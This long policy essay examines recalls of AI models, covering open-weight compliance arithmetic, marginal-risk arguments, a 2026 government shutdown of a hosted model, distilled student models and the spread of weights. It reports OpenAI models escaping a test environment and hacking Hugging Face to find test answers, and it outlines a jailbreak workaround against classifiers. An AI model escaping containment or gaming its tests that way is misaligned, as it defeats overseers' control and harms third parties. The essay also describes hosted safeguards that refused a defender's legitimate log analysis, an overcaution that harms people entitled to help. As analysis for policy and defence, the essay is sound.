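A defective Takata airbag is most likely to kill the car's owner. Some defects in AI models also harm the people who run them. If an attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model leak data or write insecure code, the people running the model are the victims and have a strong reason to replace it once they know. A recall for a backdoor could therefore rely on much the same self-interest as a car recall.

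However, people don't always comply with a recall even when it is in their interest. Millions of Takata airbags and many vulnerable copies of Log4j stayed in use, although replacing them would have protected their users. People miss the notice, put off the repair, or decide that the risk is small. A recall of a backdoored open-weight model would probably fall short of the two-thirds or so that carmakers achieve, because carmakers have dealers who can do the work and a register of owners. A few large companies that use the model commercially might do better, because their security teams watch for such warnings.

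Unlike a defect that hurts the holder, a dangerous ability gives the holder little selfish reason to comply with a recall. A company might use an open-weight model to answer customers' questions about their electricity bills. If the model turns out to be able to help someone make a pathogen, that ability neither helps nor harms the company. To comply with a recall, the company would have to test a new model, rebuild its fine-tune and perhaps interrupt its service, all for the benefit of strangers. It might still do so out of conscience, or because it fears bad publicity or legal liability. A good replacement would make compliance much more likely, and the developer could offer to pay for the switch, as carmakers pay for repairs.

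Someone who wants the pathogen values the model for the dangerous ability that prompted the recall, so no refund will persuade them to delete it. An official recall also confirms that the ability is real. The notice could even create new demand for the model, which is a reason to tell cloud companies and platforms before the public, and to say as little as possible about what the model can do.

The completion rate is a misleading measure of safety for a model recall, because the people who comply are mostly those who would never have misused the dangerous ability. In car recalls, the owners who don't respond have mostly moved house or have an old car, and their cars are about as dangerous as anyone else's or somewhat more so. A model recall could get nearly all holders to comply and still miss most of the dangerous ones.

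### What is left when 95% of the copies are gone

Suppose a model has 100,000 copies and a recall disables 95,000 of them, a much higher share than the average for US vehicle recalls in any year from 2014 to 2024. Before the recall, 1,000 of the holders are casual misusers, who use the model for things like scam messages or fake sexual images. One other holder is a determined group that wants to build a biological weapon. It has a small chance of succeeding but would do enormous harm if it did.

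Assume at first that the casual misusers lose their copies at the same rate as everyone else, so that 50 of the 1,000 remain. The determined group keeps its copy. If $s$ is the share of the expected harm that would have come from casual misuse, the share that remains is

$$0.05s + (1-s) = 1 - 0.95s.$$

The table gives the result for three imaginary models, each of which would have done 100 units of expected harm without a recall.

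| Harm before the recall | Left from casual misusers | Left from the determined group | Total left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 99 casual, 1 determined group | 4.95 | 1 | 5.95 |
| 50 casual, 50 determined group | 2.5 | 50 | 52.5 |
| 1 casual, 99 determined group | 0.05 | 99 | 99.05 |

At the same completion rate, the recall prevents about 94% of the harm from an image generator that people mainly use to humiliate each other, but less than 1% of the harm from a model whose main danger is a pandemic. The difference comes entirely from who would have done the harm.

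The example's assumption that casual misusers comply as often as honest users is optimistic. If half of the casual misusers keep their copies, 500 of the 5,000 surviving copies belong to misusers, and a model in the middle row still does 75 units of harm. The recall has then disabled 95% of the copies and prevented 25% of the harm. That could still be well worthwhile, depending on how much the recall burdens the roughly 99,000 holders who were doing nothing wrong.

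The group might also not have a copy yet when the recall begins. That is the best chance for a recall to stop it, but the group needs to find only one willing supplier among the 5,000 remaining holders. If each of them would share the model with a probability of one in a thousand, independently of the others, the chance that none would is

$$0.999^{5000} \approx 0.007,$$

or less than 1%. The group still has to find the right person, which could take weeks or months and might expose it to the police. For a group that is already looking for the model, that delay is probably the most a recall can offer.

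## The view that recall is the wrong tool

The people most likely to comply with a recall are those who were doing no harm, so opponents of recall powers over open-weight models would put the effort elsewhere. They accept that a model can turn out to be dangerous, but they argue that withdrawing it changes little while similar models remain, and that rules should target whoever controls the harmful use. They also worry that defenders would lose useful tools, and that governments or rival companies would abuse a power to switch models off. Few of them discuss recalls by name. Most were responding to proposals to ban open-weight models or restrict their release, but many of their objections also apply to a recall, because it too would make law-abiding users give up a model they rely on.

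### The open-weights letter of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Reports soon followed that the Trump administration might ban US companies from using Chinese open models. The Commerce Department had considered a related step in 2025, adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Suppliers need a licence to deal with organisations on that list. The administration also weighed sanctions on Chinese labs it suspected of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

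On 24 July, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). None of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, but OpenAI and Google signed later. The letter soon had more than 230 signatories, and Microsoft counted more than 270 by 3 August.

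The letter's signatories concede that developers can't control published weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they still oppose prohibition. They ask the US government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but they don't explain what should happen once someone demonstrates such a harm in a model that is already public, which is when a government would consider a recall.

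Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the company's position. He too rejected a ban, arguing that people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses, and that a ban applying to those businesses would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. But he disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

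In August the White House showed AI companies a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. It left out American open-weight models, although they could be added later if their capabilities leap, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, agreed with the industry that a general ban would be a terrible idea but thought that the industry's campaign "overshot its mark" by helping to win this exemption. He thought mandatory tests would have no force unless the government could also ban the models that failed them.

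The proposed restrictions on Chinese models have since become milder. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026), the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that officials were discussing in November whether to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models.

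### If comparable models remain available

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) were the first to state the marginal-risk argument in full, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They judge an open model only by the risk it adds. By that standard, recalling a model prevents only the harm that misusers couldn't do nearly as well with another model.

Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people likely to carry it out, estimates the risk that would exist without open models, and does the same for the defences. The analyst then gathers evidence of the risk open models add, judges how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of misuse with these steps and found six of them incomplete. They added that this didn't make the studies wrong, but meant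 they weren't enough on their own to show that open models increase the risk.

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. They found that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models on systems they knew better. The added risk was considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let non-experts make pictures of a specific person and many of these models ran on an iPhone or a MacBook. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to contain the general-purpose image models but called a crackdown on versions tailored to sexual images "feasible and warranted". The main source for this argument therefore supports withdrawing some derived models.

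Their judgement about software flaws is now out of date. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically. In 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate the search for flaws. By August 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.3 was outscoring leading closed models on a test of finding them. The six steps are still useful, but an analyst following them today would have to start from different facts.

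The argument against recall is weakest for the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold, because misusers have nothing comparable to switch to, except perhaps hosted models whose providers monitor users. Tse and colleagues scale their safety requirements similarly, with the most intensive evaluation and monitoring for open models that exceed the best closed models and lighter measures for those well below them. A government could scale recalls the same way, but it would have to act quickly, since most of the benefit disappears when a second developer publishes an equivalent model.

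If ten equally dangerous models are available, recalling only one achieves almost nothing, and each developer can truthfully say so about its own model. Recalling all ten might achieve a lot, but it would take cooperation between governments, above all the United States and China. MacCarthy considers such cooperation feasible for narrow, technical risks, and notes that the two countries' police already work together against child-abuse networks and scam centres.

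### Who controls the harmful use

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that the debate puts too much weight on the decision to release. A model may write a command that deletes a database, but the people who built the product around it decide whether that command can run, whether a human must approve it, and whether anyone can undo it. Buytaert would give each party duties that match what it controls. Developers would answer for testing and release, hosting sites for accurate information about each file's origin, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse.

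He compares this to road safety, where recalling the car would be an odd response to drunk driving. Carmakers have to meet safety standards, drivers have to pass a test, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

This works well for accidents and for ordinary commercial products, where a company can add an approval step and a court can hold it liable if it doesn't. It works badly for a group that runs a model on its own machines to plan an attack, because the group is both the product builder and the user, and it won't restrict itself. Penalties afterwards are little use if the attack kills thousands of people, and the group may not expect to survive or be caught. Buytaert accepts that release could be the last point of control for a model that made mass-casualty harm much easier. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any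 open-weight model did so, but he thought one eventually would.

His principle also leaves some room for a recall. Hosting platforms control downloads, and cloud companies control the computers on which many people run large models. If responsibility follows control, both would seem to have some duty to act once they learn that a model is dangerous.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best example of what defenders could lose comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of the company's infrastructure and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. To investigate, the security team needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the material to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was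 full of real attack commands. The safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on the company's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company's systems. Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready to run on their own infrastructure before an attack.

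Five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that a group of its own models had carried out the attack. The company had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards switched off, and the models had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. One was an unreleased research prototype, which OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted. A power to recall open-weight models would not have prevented this attack, and it would have slowed the investigation if it had already removed models like GLM-5.2.

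A simple calculation shows how the loss to defenders affects the case for a recall. Let $M$ be the harm that misusers would do with a model and $D$ the harm that defenders would prevent with it. A recall takes the model from a share $m$ of the misusers and a share $d$ of the defenders, who all switch to a substitute that is a fraction $q$ as useful to them. Leaving aside the model's ordinary uses, the net benefit of the recall is

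$$(1-q)(mM - dD).$$

If the substitute is nearly as good, $q$ is close to 1 and the recall prevents little harm, as the marginal-risk argument predicts, but defenders also lose little. Whether the recall does more good than harm depends on the second bracket, where defenders are at a disadvantage because they mostly obey the law. If 90% of defenders and only 30% of misusers give up the model, the recall does more good than harm only if $M$ is more than three times $D$.

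These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that both sides have equally good substitutes. Developers can improve the defenders' substitute by giving verified defenders access to hosted models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. If the substitute is 90% as useful to defenders but only 50% as useful to misusers, the recall in the example becomes worthwhile once $M$ exceeds $0.6D$. But a company under attack would have to send sensitive logs to an outside provider and depend on that provider's approval. Hugging Face doesn't treat its experience as a case against safeguards on hosted models, and has shared its feedback with the providers.

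### Who would hold the power

A government that can order people to stop using a model could do so for the wrong reasons. The proposed restrictions on Chinese models were motivated by worries about cyberattacks, but also by complaints about distillation and a wish to keep America's lead. They would have applied to harmless models too. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition", SiliconANGLE reported. Buytaert argues more mildly that rules only the largest labs can meet would protect those labs without necessarily making anyone safer.

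An order with a narrow aim can have much wider effects. In June 2026, a US export-control directive restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, including Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

Opponents of restrictions have commercial interests too. Forlini (2026) notes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and that companies building products on other firms' models want those models to be cheap. Open weights also do less to spread power than the letter implies. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that they solve only part of the problem, because people still need a lot of computing power to train and run the models.

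Refusing to create a recall power wouldn't stop governments from pressuring developers. MacCarthy describes the White House testing framework as "voluntary in name only", because a company that declines to take part risks export controls or other intervention. A law that defined when the government may order a recall could give developers more protection than they have now. Buytaert's test for blocking a release would be a good starting point. It requires clear evidence that the model makes catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that a restriction would reduce the danger rather than move access to another country or website. The ban on Chinese models would probably have failed the first part, since it depended on where a model came from, not on what it could do.

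Publishing the evidence against a model would make the recall power harder to abuse, but, like a public recall notice, it could attract people who want to misuse the model. A court or an independent panel could examine the details in private, but the public would then have to trust its judgement.

### Strengthening defences first

The alternative to recall is to prepare for a dangerous capability before it becomes common. Software maintainers can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and companies that make DNA to order can check orders for parts of dangerous viruses. These defences work whichever model the attacker used, including a closed model or a distilled copy that nobody has identified.

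Tse and colleagues make resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, part of their test for whether a model is too dangerous to release. They compare resilience with the risk from the model's capabilities, the people likely to misuse the model and the settings where they could use it. Whether a model is acceptable therefore depends partly on how well prepared a society is. This is a problem for open weights, because a developer publishes them to every country at once and the least prepared may have had no say. Tse and colleagues think open models can also strengthen resilience, but only if defenders adapt faster than capabilities improve and reach attackers.

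They may not have long. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the dispute over the letter, reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei is more worried about biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, and that defending against it would take years even in the best case. He compares that defence to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply Covid vaccines.

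A partial recall could provide some of that time. Suppose software maintainers need six months to fix the flaws that a new model can find, and misuse becomes widespread two months after its release, leaving four months of exposure. If taking the model off the main platforms delays widespread misuse by three months, the exposure falls to one month. For a biological defence that takes three years, the same delay would shorten the exposure from 34 months to 31.

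## Recalling a hosted model: Claude Fable 5 and what stayed in circulation

A hosted model should be the easiest kind to recall, because its developer and a few partners run every copy. OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 went about as well as a recall can. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out the update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions so that it would flatter users less, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Users didn't have to do anything, and the full switch took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

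Detection was the weak point. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users in a small trial liked it.

### What happens to customers' fine-tunes

Some customers pay a provider to fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) describes how this works on Amazon's cloud. Amazon makes a separate copy of the base model that only the customer can use, and trains that copy. The fine-tuned copy probably keeps most of the base model's abilities, so a recall that switched off only the base model would leave a dangerous ability available on the provider's own servers.

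Providers differ in how long they keep fine-tunes after retiring the base model. OpenAI shuts them down on the same day. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, gives them another year. It plans to retire GPT-4o on 1 October 2026 but let customers run their fine-tunes of it until 1 October 2027. OpenAI's own customers lose their GPT-4o fine-tunes eight and a half months earlier, on 14 January 2027. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, Amazon blocks new fine-tuning once it has scheduled a model for retirement, but customers can keep using existing fine-tunes and should move to another model before the final date. After that date, requests to the model fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with its developer.

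These timetables are for retiring old models. OpenAI's usual six months' notice doesn't apply if safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown, and Amazon accepts the same exception for GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model it hosts. To be able to recall a hosted model, a developer needs a similar agreement with every partner, covering the fine-tunes as well as the base model.

### How an order about foreigners became a shutdown for everyone

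Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

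On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that there was a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback, according to a source in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). Senior officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model voluntarily. They failed, and each side blames the other. An official said in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Fox Business, 2026) that the company didn't take the government's concerns seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

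Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. In it the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied to foreigners inside the United States too, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. (Specialists in export law doubt that it covers remote access to a model at all.)

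The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify each user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because a French engineer working in Chicago would also have needed a licence. That evening the company switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running. Andrew Reddie, who studies AI policy at Berkeley, accepts the practical difficulty but says a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose (Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

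Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the order as "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". "Recalling" is used loosely here, since customers had no copies to return. But the shutdown achieved the purpose of a recall by taking the model out of use in one evening.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government's central worry was that foreign adversaries would get hold of a powerful hacking tool. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model, so only its safeguards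 kept the public from using those abilities. An official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks.

Officials also told Fox Business that the safeguards had already failed, because Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later denied that the government had simply acted on a phone call. He told a House committee in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

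Anthropic disagreed about what the workaround could do. By its account, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, and it argued that the workaround had only got requests of this kind past them. The workaround wasn't a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour, and no tester had found one.

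Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit. This comparison applies the marginal-risk argument, which considers only the risk a model adds to what is already available, to a hosted model.

Anthropic also objected to the precedent and the process. It thinks that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, and that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would therefore stop nearly all new releases. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts, and it said it had received only verbal evidence. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and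 had approved its release. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this finding, but it named the models it had tested, so anyone with the Amazon researchers' report could check the result. It also said that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On the published evidence, Anthropic was probably right that this workaround added little danger. The government was also worried that someone would find a broader one, and Anthropic's tests can't rule that out. But the case for a shutdown on those grounds depends on an evaluation that outsiders can't judge.

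### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, even though it had weaker safeguards than Fable 5. On 26 June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use it again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The government could approve these users from a list, but it could not do that for the hundreds of millions of people who might use Fable 5.

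The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available around the world again on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. In return for having the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, to keep looking for security risks, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

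### The session logs

Fable 5 had been public for about three days when it became unavailable, and some users had kept logs of their sessions. These logs, often called traces, record what the user asked, the model's actions (such as editing a file or running a command) and the results. Anthropic could cut off access to the model but couldn't delete logs from its customers' computers.

The best-known collection is Glint Research's *Fable-5-traces* (2026), published on Hugging Face. It has 4,665 examples, each a single step in one of only 60 sessions. About 81% of the examples end with the model using a tool, such as running a command or editing a file, and the rest end with a written reply. The group imported 953 examples from other collections. The remaining 3,712 came from the folders of one user account, and more than half of those belonged to a single project.

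People copied the data quickly. By 16 June, four days after the shutdown, there was already a software package for loading several Fable 5 collections at once (*Load, preprocess, and manage the Fable5 agent trace datasets*). On 29 June the Hugging Face user owj0421, in *fable5*, listed five datasets with these monthly download counts:

| Dataset | Downloads by 29 June 2026 |
|---|---:|
| Glint Research's original | 38,200 |
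| armand0e's session logs | 12,100 |
| notune's collection of code repositories | 1,970 |
| lordx64's version of the Glint data, prepared for training | 1,250 |
| PawanKrd's coding examples | 647 |

That makes about 54,000 downloads in less than three weeks, since only Anthropic's testers could have collected Fable 5 data before 9 June. The number of people is certainly smaller, because one person can download a dataset many times, and so can automated programs.

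Glint Research asked someone who had uploaded an identical copy to delete it or credit the original (*Glint Research*, a request by the user CompactAI). The group said that many other copies were circulating and that it didn't feel like filing a formal copyright complaint. Another copy was still online in July, with 68 downloads a month and a plea at the bottom for people to stop sending more Fable 5 data (Glint Research's *Fable 5 Pi Agent Traces* (2026)).

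### The student models

On 14 June, two days after the shutdown, the Hugging Face user lordx64 (2026) published *Qwable-v1*, a student model trained on the Glint examples. It started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which lordx64 had already trained on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.7. The Fable 5 training stage took about 14 hours on one high-end chip and cost around $70, according to *Qwable-v2* (2026), the page for its successor.

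Qwable-v1 soon had derivatives of its own. Besides the full weights, lordx64 offered an adapter and three quantised copies, the smallest of which fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Other people made more. *Qwable-v1-oQ6-fp16*, a quantised copy by felkf, had 207 downloads in the month to 24 June, and *Qwable-v1-AWQ*, another by sahilchachra, had 115 in the month to 25 June. Someone also uploaded the whole of Qwable-v1 again under a different account. These download numbers are small compared with those for the datasets. According to lordx64's page data, Qwable-v1 itself had only 10 recorded downloads on 16 June, although 67 people had already liked it.

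Other developers trained different base models on Fable 5's outputs. *gpt-oss-120b-Fable-5-Distilled-GGUF*, by the user cloudyu, is based on OpenAI's open-weight model. In August the group TeichAI released *Qwen3.8-27B-Fable-Distill-LoRA*, an adapter for a newer Alibaba model. By then, downloads of armand0e's logs had fallen to 4,180 a month. Anthropic couldn't switch off any of these models, and it would struggle to find a derived model whose maker didn't mention Fable 5.

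### How much the students inherited

The most informative test comes from AnkitAI (2026), in *Parable-Qwen3-8B-Claude-Fable-5*, whose maker compared a small student with its own base model under the same conditions. The student had learned from the Glint examples and from a set of terminal sessions with GPT-5.5. The first measurement was its loss on examples it hadn't seen in training, which shows how badly a model predicts the next token. If the loss is $L$, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between $e^L$ equally likely tokens. Training reduced the loss from 2.162 to 0.712, and

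$$e^{2.162} \approx 8.7, \qquad e^{0.712} \approx 2.0.$$

The student went from choosing among nearly nine tokens to choosing between two, so it had become very good at writing text that looks like the logs.

The second measurement was a standard test of whether a model calls software functions correctly, a basic skill for the kind of work in the logs. The student did worse than its base model in all four categories, scoring 93.0% against 95.3% on the simplest tasks and 85.0% against 90.0% on the hardest. AnkitAI concludes that the training gives the model "the reasoning voice" and recommends the base model to anyone who needs accuracy.

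This is roughly the result to expect from so little data. A few thousand steps from 60 sessions can teach a model how Fable 5 lays out its reasoning and when it tends to open a file before editing it. They contain only a small fraction of Fable 5's knowledge, and an 8-billion-weight model may not be able to use more. The reasoning may not even be Fable 5's. A developer who prepared the data for training found that Anthropic had removed the readable reasoning from two other collections, and suggested that Glint Research either had a different kind of access or added the reasoning afterwards.

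More data didn't obviously change Qwable much. The second version used more traces and about five times as much computing. Its maker says it has the "same fundamentals as v1", with improvements in what the first version already did well, but had not yet rerun the main programming benchmark (*Qwable-v2*).

Empero AI claims much more for *Qwythos-9B-Claude-Mythos-5-1M-GGUF*, a 9-billion-weight student that it says it trained on over 500 million tokens of Mythos and Fable traces, about 40 times as much text as Qwable-v1 had. Empero reports that the student beats its base model by 34 percentage points on a broad test of knowledge and by 30 on school mathematics. If Fable 5's outputs caused these gains, a shutdown would leave a good deal of ability in circulation. But Empero generated the reasoning in the traces with its own tool, so it's unclear how much of any improvement came from Anthropic's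 models. The 34-point gain on the knowledge test is also suspiciously large for this kind of training, and might partly reflect how the base model was set up for the test.

The names of these models are a poor guide to what is in them, so they are an unreliable way to count Fable 5's descendants. The maker of *Qwable 27B* claims to have trained it on 105 trillion tokens from Claude Mythos and Fable 5. That is more than eight million times the data behind Qwable-v1 and not remotely plausible for a small developer. The maker of another supposed Fable 5 student, who wanted to show how easily a polished page and a famous name attract downloads, admits to using ten examples, only five of them from Fable 5, and about three minutes of training.

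Interest in the logs lasted well beyond the shutdown. *TraceForge* (2026), a paper on distillation, cites a TeichAI collection of Fable 5 sessions, with an access date of 26 October. Fable 5 had been back online for almost four months by then, so the collection may include sessions recorded after its return.

The Fable 5 case is reassuring about the students partly because the model was public for three days, hobbyists did the collecting, and most of the logs cover ordinary programming. A company that set out to copy a hosted model over several months could gather far more examples and choose them to teach a particular skill. Fable 5's safeguards also helped limit what ended up in the logs, because an answer that a classifier blocks never reaches the user's computer. Someone who gets past the safeguards and saves the result, such as a working exploit, can use it after the shutdown without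 training a student.

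## How open weights spread, and what happened when models were pulled

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, people outside the company kept only logs and the small models they had trained on those logs. The developer of an open-weight model is in a much weaker position, because other people already have the model. The further the weights have spread, the weaker that position is. Most of the public evidence about how far weights spread comes from Hugging Face.

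### More than three million models

Hugging Face hosted 1.86 million models in July 2025, the month that *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) gives for the data behind Laufer and colleagues' family trees. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026), a paper on comparing models by their weights, reports 3,265,679 on 23 November. The total grew by about three quarters in 16 months, but growth slowed from more than 3,000 models a day before February to about 2,400 a day afterwards. These rates leave out any models that people uploaded and then deleted.

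More than half of the models on the platform in 2025 had fewer than 200 downloads each, and together they made up only 2.4% of all downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. A search that ignored them would miss few users, but it could miss a dangerous model, since a version made for a small criminal group might have only a dozen downloads.

Wei and colleagues found usable records of descent for 750,495 models, or 29% of the total. After removing faulty links, they had a network of 61,386 base models and their derivatives:

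| Type of derivative | Number on 3 February 2026 |
|---|---:|
| Adapters | 270,177 |
| Fine-tunes | 243,502 |
| Quantised copies | 124,908 |
| Merges | 14,455 |

The large number of adapters helps a recall, because an adapter doesn't work without its base model. In many model families, deleting the base model would disable a good share of the derivatives, at least until their users found another copy of it. IBM's Granite 3.1 is an exception, because its base model had no adapters.

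Derivatives are also very unevenly distributed. Most models have few children or none, and Wei and colleagues found that the numbers for the rest roughly follow a power law with an exponent of 1.92. Among models with at least five children, the share with $k$ or more is then about

$$\left(\frac{k}{5}\right)^{-0.92},$$

so about 12% of them have 50 or more children and 1.4% have 500 or more. An average model would therefore be fairly easy to deal with. A capable, popular model, which is the kind a government is most likely to worry about, would not. Alibaba's Qwen models had over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, according to Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China.

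Whoever runs a recall would have to follow the links only from parent to child. In Wei and colleagues' network, 299,490 models (44% of the total) are connected if you follow links both ways. That group includes Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and one of the Qwen models, which three companies trained independently. A single merge is enough to join two otherwise unrelated families.

### Where people get their copies

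Many people download models from someone other than the developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives download shares for models that were less than a year old in August 2025. An account called lmstudio-community had 16.4% of these downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. Together with two similar organisations, comfy and mlx-community, it had over 22%. All three convert other developers' models, often by quantising them, into formats that run efficiently on ordinary machines.

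These repackaged copies stay online if a developer deletes its own page. But three organisations are easy to contact and have little reason to keep distributing a model that its developer has declared dangerous. If all three cooperated, the developer could cut off a large source of downloads in an afternoon.

Some lineages run to nearly 40 generations, but most downloads go to models close to the original. In a sample of 2,875 very popular models, which account for about half of all downloads, 7% of downloads went to models with "2+ series of derivations". The share may be higher among less popular models, which the sample leaves out.

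The same sample shows that developers could rarely contact their users. Some models on Hugging Face are *gated*, meaning users must accept conditions, and sometimes share their contact details, before they can download. In 2025, gated models made up about 3.6% of downloads, and only a third of those were for models that required users to share information. For nearly all the other downloads, the developer doesn't have users' names. Gating a model from the start is an easy way to prepare for a recall.

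Model size also affects a recall, because a large model is harder to run in secret. The average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion weights, but the median had 406 million, which would fit on a phone. Many small models only classify text or images, so the median is a poor guide to the models most likely to need recalling.

### How fast a family grows

Laufer and colleagues plotted the growth of the ten largest families on Hugging Face and found S-shaped curves. A few people build on the model at first, then many do, and eventually interest fades. The logistic function is a standard description of this pattern. If a family will eventually have $K$ members, the number at time $t$ is

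$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}},$$

where $r$ sets how steep the curve is and $t_0$ is the time at which the family reaches half its final size. Suppose that a model will eventually have 1,000 derivatives, that it reaches half of them after six months, and that $r$ is 1 per month. It then has about 18 derivatives after two months and 982 after ten.

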